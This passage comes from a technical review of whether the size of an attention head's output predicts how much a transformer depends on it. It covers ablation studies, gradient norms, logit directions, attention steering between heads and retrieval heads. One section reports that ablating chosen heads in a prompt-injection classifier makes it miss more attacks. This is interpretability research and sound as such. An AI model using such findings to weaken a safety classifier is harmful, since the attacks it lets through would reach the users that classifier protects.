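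This is a problem for rankings based on raw norms. In a model like GPT-2 XL, where attention outputs grow with depth through most of the network, many of the smallest heads would be in the early layers. Deleting the smallest heads first would therefore tend to start with the layers where damage may be greatest. Ranking heads by layer-relative norms avoids this bias, but it assumes that heads equally small for their layer are equally dispensable, whether the layer is early or late.

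The same experiment shows that a large output can be harmful. Liu and Liu multiplied the altered attention output in each of the top eight layers by a factor between 0 and 1, and searched for the factors that gave the best predictions on ordinary text. The best factors were 0.8 for the top layer and 0.2 or less for the other seven, including three that were exactly 0. Rescaling raised accuracy on GSM8K from 1.29% to 36.16%. The unscaled output was likely too large for the later layers because a token's own value vector hasn't been shortened by averaging.

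#### Replacing a head's attention pattern

Li and colleagues tested single heads in a 124-million-parameter model by replacing one head's attention weights with a fixed average pattern, rather than removing the head. They measured the increase in loss on held-out text and checked how well several scores had predicted it. Head norm predicted the increase less well than a score based on how much the replacement rotated the residual stream.

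This result is expected, because a head with a large output can attend in nearly the same way to every text, and fixing its pattern then changes its output very little. The result is evidence against using output norm to find heads whose attention can be frozen, but it is weaker evidence about which heads can be removed.

### Gradient norm is a different measure

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested whether the size of a component's gradient predicts its importance. The gradient is with respect to the component's weights, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in them, not how much the component adds to the residual stream.

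Ye trained small transformers with four layers of four heads to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers. Each model had 20 components, including the MLPs. Ye then ablated each component on longer lists and compared the loss in accuracy with the gradient norm. With mean ablation, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting. In one of the ten sorting models it was −0.18. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 and 0.34.

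The two kinds of norm are related. At a single token, the gradient with respect to a head's output block has the norm

‖z_h‖ · ‖∇L‖

so within a layer it would rank heads in exactly the same order as their pre-projection norms. Ye's measure also includes the value matrix, and it combines gradients from many tokens, which can cancel. The larger difference is between layers, because ‖∇L‖ varies with depth.

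Most of the errors on sorting followed this pattern. The method tended to overrate heads in the second layer, where the average gradient norm was 0.172, and underrate those in the fourth, where it was 0.052. Dividing by each layer's average would remove the difference between layers, so Ye's results don't show that layer-relative output norms would fail in the same way.

Ye's overrated components also mattered more as a group than individually. Removing one of them from a sorting model lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing a model's overrated components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times more damage than the individual results predict, but that ratio compares removing several components with removing one. If a model had two to four of them, adding their individual effects would predict a loss of 6 to 12 points, and the joint effect would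 be roughly four to seven times that. This still suggests substantial redundancy, which norms don't measure either.

### Removing the heads that contribute most

If size predicts importance, removing the largest contributors should do unusual damage. Bouger and colleagues tried a version of this on their prompt-injection classifier. They measured contribution with the ALTI proximity score instead of the norm, and compared three ways of choosing six heads to ablate:

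- the heads with the largest contributions
- the heads that push the classifier's output most strongly towards one answer
- the heads with the highest combined score, which multiplies the two and also weights each layer by its contribution

They made one set of choices using attacks the classifier had caught, and another using harmless prompts it had correctly passed. The table gives the fall in F1, which balances missed attacks against false alarms. F1 was about 0.912 before ablation.

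| Heads chosen on | Rule | Fall in F1 | Extra attacks missed | Change in harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught attacks | Contribution | 0.007 | 117 | +8 |
| Caught attacks | Direction | 0.009 | 161 | +32 |
| Caught attacks | Combined | 0.014 | 257 | +50 |
| Harmless prompts | Contribution | 0.009 | 130 | −8 |
| Harmless prompts | Direction | 0.015 | 273 | +47 |
| Harmless prompts | Combined | 0.009 | 138 | −9 |

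In both groups, selecting heads by direction identified more damaging heads than selecting them by contribution. Combining the two measures helped for the attacks, but direction alone worked best for the harmless prompts. This fits Michel and colleagues' formula for estimating a head's effect, which depends on both the direction and the length of the head's contribution.

The six heads that contributed most on harmless prompts were hardly needed to classify those prompts. Without them, the classifier passed only 8 fewer harmless prompts out of about 20,000 but missed 130 more attacks out of about 10,000. A head can evidently contribute a lot to the representation of one kind of input, while removing it mainly affects how the model classifies another. The classifier may also default to "harmless", in which case damaging almost any head would make it miss attacks.

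All six effects are small, and Bouger and colleagues suspect that other heads compensate. They compared the three rules only with one another, so the results don't show whether six random heads would have done less damage.

### Heads whose norm changes with the text

A head's average output norm may matter less than how the norm varies between inputs. If a head's output norm is larger on stories than on other text, the model may use that head to process stories. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* tested this idea in three models.

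The researchers scored texts for narrativity, or how strongly they read as stories, by averaging ratings of their characters, sequence of events and imagined world. They used 13,530 texts rated by a language model to find heads whose average pre-projection norm had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity. They then ablated those heads together on 394 other texts rated by people, and measured the correlation between narrativity and the increase in the model's loss. A correlation of 1 would mean that the increase grew steadily with narrativity, and 0 would mean no relationship.

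They did the same for individual MLP neurons and for features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break the residual stream down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

| Model | Selected heads | Random heads | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
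| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

In Llama, the selected heads have a weak effect, but it is clearly different from that of random heads. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.17 to 0.37 for the selected heads and −0.13 to 0.02 for the random ones. In GPT-2 small there is no sign of a selective effect, but only two heads met the threshold.

These figures measure how selectively the damage falls on stories, not how large it is, so they don't show that heads matter less for stories than features do. The study also ablated only 28 heads in Llama but 1,211 features, and a small total effect is harder to distinguish from noise.

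Another explanation is that a norm measures only a vector's length, not its direction. A feature's activation measures how strongly the residual stream points in a particular direction, so it can pick out a specific kind of content. A head can write equally long vectors for a story and a recipe even when those vectors carry different information. Choosing heads by changes in norm would miss such a head, even if the model relied on it heavily for stories.

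### A head's role can change while its norm stays the same

Nam and colleagues found that a head's importance is often unstable, although comparing norm with importance assumes that it is stable. They attached a gate between 0 and 1 to every head in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, kept the models' weights fixed, and trained the gates to improve each model's predictions on one task at a time.

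They trained each set of gates twice from the same starting point, adding a slight pressure to keep heads the first time and to remove them the second. With G⁺ for a head's gate under pressure to keep it and G⁻ for its gate under pressure to remove it, they scored each head as follows:

- facilitating: G⁻, which is high if the gate stays open despite the pressure to close
- interfering: 1 − G⁺, which is high if the gate closes despite the pressure to stay open
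- irrelevant: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻), which is high if the gate simply follows the pressure

On syntax tasks, 63.0% of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5, and 25.6% had a facilitation score of at least 0.5. The shares were similar on common-sense questions, at 64.6% and 27.4%. In mathematics, only 39.0% of heads met the threshold for irrelevance, while 52.6% met it for facilitation. These distributions were very similar across the four models, despite their different sizes and training.

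The shares of heads classed as irrelevant are much larger than the 12% that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero on MMLU, but the two results don't conflict. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates to one task and adjusted them all together, so they could find a combination of heads that works well without the rest. They also didn't require accuracy to stay within 1%. A head that is irrelevant in this sense may still be useful for another task, or for the same task alongside different heads.

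Across all the tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten runs with different random seeds, but few had the same role in every run. In Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads facilitated syntax in at least one run, while only 1.4% did so in all ten. The corresponding figures for mathematics were 75.0% and 25.3%.

Nam and colleagues didn't measure norms, but their results limit how well norms could predict these roles. On a given set of texts, a head's average norm in the intact model doesn't depend on the seed used to fit the gates. About two thirds of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B facilitated syntax in some runs but not others. No fixed score, including the norm, could predict those heads' roles in every run, because the roles depended on which other heads remained active.

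## How can a small contribution have a large effect?

The norm of a head's contribution is the distance it moves the residual stream, but the effect of that movement depends on later layers. A short vector can change the answer if it points in a direction that those layers respond to strongly. A head with a small average norm may also write long vectors on the few tokens where the model uses it.

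### The sensitivity bound

Let x be the residual stream at one token position, just after a head has added its contribution c. Let F(x) be the outcome of interest, such as the difference between the logits of two possible answers. The gradient of F at x, written g, gives the change in F for a tiny step in any direction. Removing the head changes the outcome by about

F(x) − F(x − c) ≈ ⟨g, c⟩ ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖c‖

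This is Michel, Levy and Neubig's estimate with F in place of the loss. If ‖g‖ is 0.1, a contribution of norm 0.5 can change the logit difference by at most 0.05. If ‖g‖ is 20, the limit is 10, and a change that large would overturn almost any answer. A small norm therefore keeps the effect small only if the rest of the network isn't very sensitive to changes in the direction of c.

A head with a small output can have as much effect as a head with a larger output in the same layer only if its output is more closely aligned with g. Wang (2026) proves in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that the squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages exactly 1/d in d dimensions. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and g typically has a magnitude of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A vector pointing exactly along g therefore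 has 64 times the effect of a typical random vector of the same length.

The estimate fails when the gradient changes a lot between x and x − c. Suppose a later neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and a head lowers that input from 0.7 to −0.3. The gradient at −0.3 is zero, so the estimate predicts that removing the head would have no effect, but removing it would raise the neuron's output from 0 to 0.7.

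Averaging the gradient along the straight line from x − c to x makes the equation exact, and the bound then holds with the largest gradient norm on that line. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use this averaged gradient, known as integrated gradients, to find which earlier outputs make a head attend where it does.

Researchers can also shortlist heads with a gradient-based score and then test them by ablation. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) derive bounds that, under certain conditions, link such scores to the effects of interventions. They varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how this changed Pythia-410M's preference between two answers. Ablating 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols.

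### Writing directly to the logits

The simplest way for a head with a small output to have a large effect is to write directly in a direction that favours one answer over another. For any two tokens, the difference between their logits is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector called the logit direction. For simplicity, we assume this vector has length 1 and leave out the final normalisation, which scales every head's contribution by the same factor.

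In 4,096 dimensions, a head with an output of norm 10 in a random direction typically moves the difference up or down by about 10 × 0.016, or 0.16. A head with an output of norm 1 and a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.6. An output in a random direction would need a norm of about 38 to typically have an effect that large.

Each head in Llama 3.1 8B can write only to a 128-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. If that subspace were randomly oriented, the highest cosine the head could reach with a given logit direction would be about √(128/4096), or 0.18. A head with a cosine of 0.6 must therefore have an output block that training has aligned with that answer, or with a group of answers that includes it.

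Wang compared GPT-2 small's heads with its unembedding, the matrix that converts the residual stream to logits, and the results suggest that training shapes the directions heads write in. Heads in the first layer matched the unembedding much more closely than chance. In the last five layers, some heads matched it more closely than chance and others less closely. Each score averages over all the directions a head can write in, so it doesn't give the head's cosine with a particular answer.

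On a long-context retrieval task, *HydraHead* found that a few heads in each layer added substantially to the correct answer's logit, while many added almost nothing. It doesn't compare these contributions with the norms of the heads' outputs, so some of the heads that added almost nothing could have large outputs in directions that don't affect the answer.

#### Changes that softmax ignores

A large change to the logits can leave the model's output probabilities unchanged, because softmax, which converts logits to probabilities, depends only on the differences between logits. For example, if a head adds 3 to every logit, the probabilities stay the same.

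Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use a measure with this property built in. If a is the list of amounts that a component adds to the logits, and p is the model's output probabilities, its effectiveness is

½ · average of Var_p(a)

The variance weights each token by its probability and is averaged over the training text. It approximates how far the output probabilities would move without the component. The variance is zero when the component adds the same amount to every logit, since this leaves the probabilities unchanged.

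The measure also depends on the affected token's probability. Suppose a component adds 1 to a single token's logit. The effectiveness is 0.125 nats if that token has a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.0005 nats, or 250 times less, if the probability is 0.001. A head with a small output that promotes one of two similarly likely top tokens can therefore have more effect than a head with a large output that promotes a very unlikely token.

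Turner and colleagues applied this measure to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between interpretable units, such as input tokens and output logits. The largest connection from the token "IN" to any logit favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the token's most effective connections.

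Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, a much better result than removing the smallest ones. This result is for connections in a tiny model, but the size of a head's output could also be a poor measure of its effect.

### Redirecting a later head

A head can also matter by changing where a later head attends. The later head might move a long vector, while the earlier head only influences which position that vector comes from. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiple-choice questions, where the model has to attend to one of the listed answers and the interesting computation is how it chooses which one.

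Before softmax, the later head's score for position j is

s_j = xᵀ Ω x_j

where x is the current token's vector, x_j is the vector at position j, and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. (The usual scaling factor is absorbed into Ω.) If an earlier head adds c to x, the score changes by cᵀΩx_j. Leaving normalisation aside, this is exact, because the score is linear in x. The length of Ωx_j is the gain: the amount that a write of length 1, pointing in the right direction, would add to the score.

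Suppose the later head gives two positions equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.50. An earlier head then adds a vector of norm 0.5 in the direction that most raises the first position's score, without changing the second position's score. With a gain of 8 per unit of norm, the first score rises by 4, and the first position's weight becomes e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 0.98.

Suppose the later head would write a vector of norm 10 if it attended fully to either position, and the two vectors are perpendicular. Its contribution then changes by a vector of norm about 6.8. The original write had a norm of 0.5, so the later head has amplified it nearly 14 times.

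The amplification depends heavily on the starting scores:

| Before the write | Weight before | Weight after adding 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two positions tied | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Target already ahead by 4 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| Target behind by 8 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 positions tied | 0.001 | 0.05 |

A small write can therefore be decisive when a later head is close to a tie between a few positions. In long texts, where more positions can compete, the score has to change more. With 1,000 positions tied, the target's score must rise by about 6.9 for it to receive half of the attention.

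The gradient gives a poor estimate here too. In the intact model the weight is already 0.98, where the softmax curve is nearly flat, so the first-order estimate of the change is 0.07, while the real change is 0.48. Taking the gradient at the tie instead gives an estimate of 1.0, about twice the real change.

Several heads could also supply the same signal. If four heads each add 1 to the score, removing one lowers the weight only from 0.98 to 0.95, but removing all four returns it to 0.50. Jermyn and colleagues found preliminary evidence of such sharing. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, using features that could draw on several heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

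#### Where the gain comes from

Singular value decomposition splits Ω into a sum of simple channels:

Ω = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each channel compares one direction in the current token's vector, u_k, with one direction in the attended token's vector, v_k. The singular value σ_k sets the channel's strength. Ignoring signs, a write along u_k has a gain of σ_k multiplied by the amount of v_k in the attended token. A gain of 8 could come from a singular value of 8 and an amount of 1, or from a singular value of 0.8 and an amount of 10.

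*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) similarly describes a head as passing information between two tokens when they activate matching directions together and the corresponding singular values are large enough.

But the most important channels can have small singular values. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examined heads in Pythia-160M that help with sentences like the Mary-and-John example. They subtracted the average score of the other positions from the attended position's score, then split this difference into channels. One to four channels typically accounted for the difference, and the largest contributions often came from the channels with the smallest singular values.

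Those channels could contribute so much only if the tokens had large components in the matching directions. If the large component is in the attended token, the gain for a small head's write could still be high. If it is in the current token, the signal may be large in the residual stream too, which would make this a poor example of a small write with a large effect.

### Low-rank channels between heads

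The best evidence for the indirect route comes from studies that find that heads communicate through one or a few directions, often called low-rank channels. But "low-rank" refers only to the number of directions, and a vector in a single direction can still be very long.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied how heads in GPT-2 small stop a later head from copying the repeated name in the Mary-and-John task. They scored how well the matrix of an earlier head matches that of a later one:

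C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

W determines what the earlier head writes, R determines what the later head responds to, and each norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Whole-head scores were too noisy to identify heads known to interact. When the researchers split each earlier head into its 64 singular components, one component often stood out. In one head, a single component scored five standard deviations above that head's average.

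They then set one component at a time to zero and measured the later head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the highest-scoring component generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, but had little effect in one of the four heads. Swapping the signal between prompts that differed only slightly removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names, but made the model choose the other name only 35% of the time.

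These results support the idea that a few directions control the later head's attention, but they don't establish that short vectors are enough. The score C divides out the size of both matrices, so it stays the same if a head's output becomes ten times longer or shorter.

In another experiment, the model had to name the item missing from a repeated list. Merullo and colleagues replaced three heads' outputs with multiples of fixed directions, trying multiples from −100 to 100. Choosing the multiples according to the correct answer's position raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%, but some of the replacement vectors may have been much longer than the heads' normal outputs. They found no such low-rank channel when they tested an earlier head's effect on a later head's keys.

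Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for channels on each prompt instead of relying on the weights alone. They split each of GPT-2 small's attention scores into 64 terms, one per channel. Usually 20 or fewer terms, and often just two or three, accounted for the score. The remaining terms cancelled, partly because the researchers defined noise as the largest set of terms with a sum of zero or less.

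The direct predecessor of the method by Franco, Rohr and colleagues also ranked signals by their effect on scores before softmax. That ranking can select signals that raise the scores of many positions together and hardly change where the head attends. The newer method ranks each combination of earlier component and channel by its effect on the final attention weight, then removes the top-ranked combinations until that weight falls below a threshold. For the Mary-and-John task in Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the average traced network from 688 components to 87, and most signals used a single channel.

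They also ablated some of these signals, which often had a measurable effect on the model's performance even though the residual stream kept nearly the same length and its cosine with the original was close to 0.99. This is the closest evidence that a small write can matter by steering attention, but the change may still be larger than what many single heads contribute. With equal lengths and a cosine of exactly 0.99, the stream has moved by √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or about 14% of its length. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show that a head with a small output norm was responsible.

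### Would later layers amplify noise too?

A write of norm 0.5 that later layers amplify is fairly robust to a single noisy vector, even though the same layers also amplify noise. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, a random vector of norm 0.5 typically has a component of only 0.008 in the direction the later head responds to. With a gain of 8, it changes the score by about 0.06 and moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.52 or 0.48. Random noise would need a norm of 32 to match the signal's effect on the score.

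The objection is stronger when many heads write at once. If 500 earlier heads each added a random vector of norm 10, their combined component in the relevant direction would typically be about 3.5, while the signal is 0.5. To reduce this combined component to the size of the signal, the other heads' typical cosine with that direction would have to fall to 0.0022, a seventh of the random level.

High dimension therefore protects a small signal only if training also keeps other outputs out of the signal's direction, or makes them predictable enough for later layers to adjust for them.

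Wang found signs of the first kind of protection. In 34% of head pairs in GPT-2 small, the later head's key-side reading directions matched the earlier head's output significantly less than chance. For query-side directions, the figure was 27%. In two Pythia models, these unusually weak matches appeared only after the first thousand training steps, later than the unusually strong ones. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella saw a similar pattern in their toy model, where features that affected attention became nearly perpendicular to the others during training.

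But Wang's map shows which channels the weights allow, not how much the heads write into them. Franco and Crovella observe that most earlier heads write at least something into the directions that each later head uses for its queries or keys, so some noise evidently remains.

Softmax can make a later head less sensitive to noise once a signal has put one position well ahead. If two positions have tied scores, noise that shifts the difference by 1 moves the weight on one of them from 0.50 to either 0.73 or 0.27. If a signal has already put one position ahead by 4, the same noise moves that position's weight only between 0.95 and 0.99. Noise that raises all the positions' scores equally has no effect on the weights.

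#### Noise in the direct route

A head that writes directly to the logits lacks some of this protection, because its contribution is added to those of the other heads. If all 32 heads in a layer wrote random vectors of norm 10, together they would typically change a logit difference by about 0.88. This is more than the 0.6 from the small head with a cosine of 0.6, so the random contributions would often outweigh that head's. The small head can be decisive only if the other heads mostly write little in that logit direction, or if the two answers' logits are already close.

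Training seems to limit harmful effects on the logits, at least in Turner and colleagues' tiny model. The moderately effective connections included both harmful and helpful ones, but the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

#### What happens when researchers delete random directions

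Wang also deleted two directions from the residual stream at every layer and measured how well the model could still copy repeated sequences of random tokens. Wang chose directions that many heads use and that carry more information about a token's position than about its identity. In GPT-2 small, deleting them removed 92.3% of the copying ability, while deleting a random pair removed 0.2%. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) likewise found that removing random directions at each layer had little effect compared with removing directions chosen for the property under study.

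These comparisons show that models are far more sensitive to some directions than others, but they don't match the deletions by size, so deleting a chosen direction may remove much more of the stream's length than deleting a random one.

The problem is clearest in Pythia-6.9B, where deleting two of 4,096 dimensions removed 89.5% of the copying ability. One of the deleted directions overlapped strongly with the coordinates with the largest activations. The deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats. This is severe general damage, since guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. In GPT-2 small, the deleted directions overlapped little with the largest coordinates, and the loss rose by 1.6 nats.

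Not every model withstands random deletions, either. In GPT-Neo-125M, deleting random pairs of directions removed 60–98% of the copying ability. A more direct test of the noise objection would replace a small head's output with random vectors of the same length and check whether they disturb the later head as much as removing the real signal does.

### Rare activation hidden by averages

Some heads look small only because researchers average over tokens where they are idle. Suppose a head writes a vector of norm 10 on 1% of tokens and 0.1 on the rest. Its average norm is

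0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

A rarely active head can have an average output norm five times smaller than that of a head that always writes a vector of norm 1, even though its output is ten times larger on the tokens where it is active. In this example, its root mean square norm is about 1.0, so even that measure would only make the two heads look equal.

Averaging can also hide the head's effect, as with the rare MMLU subject described earlier. A fair test would measure the head's norm and effect on the tokens where it is active.

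GPT-2 small's name-suppressing heads are specialized, like the Llama 2 7B head that is active mainly on code. Merullo and colleagues found that, on ordinary web text, these heads are active mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. They don't report how much larger the heads' outputs become there.

The noise objection is weak here because the signal isn't small on the 1% of tokens that matter. On the other 99%, an output of norm 0.1 in a random direction would typically change a logit difference by less than 0.002.

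Sampling is a bigger problem. If a head is active in only 1% of documents, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case no statistic computed from the sample would show the head's larger outputs. Even with a large sample, some statistics miss these outputs. If a head is active on 1% of tokens, the 95th percentile of its norm is still 0.1, while the 99.5th percentile is 10.

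## Which small-norm heads have been shown to be critical?

No published study appears to show that a particular head in a language model both writes a short vector and is critical. Researchers have found many critical heads, and some of these affect the answer mainly through later heads. But they have rarely reported how long the heads' vectors are. The best-known cases fall into three grades:

- Grade A: the researchers measured the head's norm and its causal effect.
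- Grade B: they measured its causal effect and found a small direct effect on the logits, but didn't report its norm.
- Grade C: they measured only its causal effect.

| Heads | Model | What the researchers changed | Small direct effect? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | GPT-2 small | Input to induction heads | Yes | B |
| Duplicate-token heads | GPT-2 small | Input to S-inhibition heads | Yes | B |
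| S-inhibition heads | GPT-2 small | Input to name-copying heads | Yes | B |
| Retrieval heads that write the answer | Qwen3-1.7B | The head's output | No | C |
| Retrieval heads that feed other heads | Qwen3-1.7B | Input to the heads that write the answer | Not reported separately | C |
| Heads that use a task vector | Llama 3.1 8B | The outputs of a tenth of the heads together | Not reported | C |
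| Heads that settle conflicts between facts | GPT-2 | Attention weights | Not established | C |

None of them reaches grade A. Grade B can't substitute for grade A, because a direct effect depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. If the logit direction has length 1, a head that writes a vector of norm 10 at a cosine of 0.002 changes the logit difference by 0.02. A head that writes a vector of norm 0.1 at a cosine of 0.2 changes it by the same amount. Both direct effects are tiny, but the first vector is a hundred times longer.

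### The heads behind the Mary-and-John task

The most detailed map of critical heads is still the one that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 for GPT-2 small. They sorted the 26 heads in their circuit into seven groups. Four of these groups pass information to other heads instead of writing the answer themselves. One consists of induction heads, described below. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the other three work as follows:

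- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and record that the name has appeared before.
- Previous-token heads attend from each token to the one before it, and record which token that was.
- S-inhibition heads attend from the last word to the second "John", and steer the name-copying heads away from that name. (The S stands for the subject of the sentence.)

Previous-token heads matter because induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, depend on them. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and predicts that B comes next. It can find B only if the vector at B's position encodes that A came just before, and a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds that information.

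Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer. They first patched each head's path to the logits. Only a few heads, which either copy the correct name or suppress it, had much direct effect. They then patched the inputs to the name-copying heads' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. The same procedure led from the S-inhibition heads to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and from the induction heads to the previous-token heads.

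This is good evidence that a head can matter without writing the answer. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, swapping the S-inhibition signal removed almost all of the logit difference. But neither study reports the norms of the heads involved.

Huang's 2026 audit of GPT-2 small offers a partial check on a different task, copying a repeated list. It zeroed heads one at a time. The five heads whose removal most damaged copying included head 10 of the first layer, counting from zero, which Wang and colleagues list as a duplicate-token head. Neither of their two previous-token heads was in the top five, although induction heads continue repeated lists and rely on previous-token heads to do so. One explanation is that each previous-token head compensates when the other is zeroed.

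Katz and Belinkov could have produced a grade A case, but they didn't give norms for the heads in the circuit. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 medium by norm and traced the Mary-and-John sentence through GPT-2 small. They drew the model's computation as a graph and labelled each vector with the token it most strongly promotes. The graph closely matched the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the name-copying and name-suppressing heads.

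In one late layer, the attention output promoted "John" most, with "Mary" second at about 2%. After the model added this output to the residual stream, "Mary" had a probability of almost 93%. So an attention output read on its own can be a poor guide to what the model predicts after adding that output to the stream.

Katz and Belinkov's graph is also biased against small contributions, because it shows only the strongest connections at each step and drops anything left unconnected. They acknowledge that less active neurons could still matter to the prediction, and that they used no causal tests.

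### Are these heads likely to have small norms?

Their attention patterns suggest that these heads have large outputs, at least at the positions where they perform their function. A previous-token head attends mostly to one token at nearly every position, so its output isn't shortened by averaging many value vectors. Unless its value vectors are short or its output block shrinks them, its norm should be above the average for its layer.

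S-inhibition heads also attend mainly to one token, the second "John", when they affect the answer. Duplicate-token heads likewise attend mainly to one token when they act at a repeated name. At other positions, both kinds of head may have nothing useful to attend to and attend to a sink instead, so their average output norms could be small even if their norms are large at the positions where they affect the answer.

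This is an inference from attention patterns, and a low gain in the output block could make it wrong for any of these heads. But it's a reason not to use the circuit as an example of small-norm heads. The inference would be easy to check in GPT-2 small, because the 26 heads are known and the sentences are simple to generate.

### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads find a specific piece of information in a long text and help the model to repeat it. *HydraHead*, from researchers at Alibaba, measured the importance of all 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B on five "needle in a haystack" tasks, where the model has to find a fact hidden in unrelated text. For each task the researchers made eight pairs of prompts, about 4,000 tokens long, that differed only in the correct answer. They scored each head as

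importance = (m − m_patched) / (m − m_other)

Here m is the average logit difference between the two answers on the original prompt, with slightly more weight on the first tokens of the answer. m_other is the same quantity on the other prompt, and m_patched is the quantity on the original prompt when the head's output comes from the other prompt. A score of 0 means the patch doesn't change m, and a score of 1 means it changes m as much as replacing the whole prompt does.

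They held the outputs of later attention layers fixed during this test so that later heads couldn't compensate. They called the high-scoring heads receivers, then used path patching to find senders, which influence the answer through the receivers. They repeated the search for heads that feed the senders and found no new contributions after about two rounds.

Only 29 heads, or 6.5%, had an importance of at least 0.01, while 407 scored below 0.005. The cutoff is lenient, since a head can qualify by accounting for 1% of the difference between the two prompts. The knockout test is more convincing. Replacing the outputs of the top 1% of heads (four or five) reduced retrieval accuracy from nearly perfect to a small fraction. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the researchers instead replaced several randomly chosen heads.

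The random heads weren't matched to the important ones by layer or norm, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain. Receivers have a clear direct effect, so they belong in grade C. Senders with a weak direct effect would qualify for grade B, but the main results don't split the 29 heads by role.

*HydraHead* also reports a Gini coefficient for heads' retrieval importance scores, which averages 0.622 per layer and ranges from 0.399 to 0.915. This is not the missing measurement of how unequal head norms are, because a layer could have very unequal importance scores even if all its heads had the same norm.

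#### A measurement of size next to importance

The researchers ranked heads by their combined importance for retrieval and general ability, in order to build a model that takes less compute to run. They kept ordinary attention in the top quarter of the heads and replaced the others with linear attention, which compresses the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. After retraining, the model found single facts in texts of up to 32,000 tokens 98.70% of the time, compared with 59.40% when the same number of heads kept ordinary attention but were chosen at random from the whole network.

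Using ordinary attention in the same head positions in every layer gave 85.63%, much better than the random choice. So the 39-point gap is partly due to how the ordinary heads are distributed across layers, not just to which heads were chosen. Because the researchers retrained each version, the comparison shows where the model benefits from ordinary attention, not how much the original model depended on each head's output.

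The researchers then compared the root mean square of the replaced and retained heads' pre-projection outputs in the retrained model. In the last ten of the 28 layers, the replaced heads had larger outputs, with the ratio peaking at 6.2 in the final layer. In the first 18 layers, the retained heads' outputs were up to five times as large as the replaced heads' in some layers, while the replaced heads' were up to 1.5 times as large in others.

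The late layers don't provide a grade A result, even though the heads kept for their importance write much shorter vectors there than the rest. The kept heads use softmax attention and the others use linear attention, and the researchers attribute the gap to the limit that only softmax places on the size of an output. The figures are therefore little guide to how large the same heads were in the original Qwen model. The new model also rescales every head's output to a common size before the output matrix, so the difference doesn't reach the residual stream in that form.

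### Heads that carry task information

Language models can often learn a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Work from 2024 suggested that certain heads summarise the task. Adding up their outputs gives a "function vector", and inserting it when the prompt has no examples can make the model do the task. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) object that researchers usually choose these heads by ablating them one at a time and measuring the change in the output probability, which ignores how the heads interact.

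Their alternative is to train a vector directly. The trained vectors averaged 83.49% accuracy over seven tasks when inserted halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 37.30% for function vectors and a little under 80% for prompts with eight examples. So at this depth, the summed outputs of the selected heads recovered only part of what the model can do.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the later heads that make use of the trained vector. They scored each head as

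|a| · |∂p/∂a|

where a is the head's output at the last token and p is the probability of the correct answer. Setting the outputs of the top 10% of heads to zero lowered accuracy far more than doing the same to a random 10%.

This score favours heads with large outputs. A head whose output is a tenth as long as another's needs a gradient ten times larger to get the same score. Unlike the estimate by Michel and colleagues, the score also ignores the angle between the output and the gradient, so a head can score highly even if removing it would barely change the answer. A head with a small output could still make the top 10%, but the study doesn't report output and gradient sizes separately, so we can't tell whether any did.

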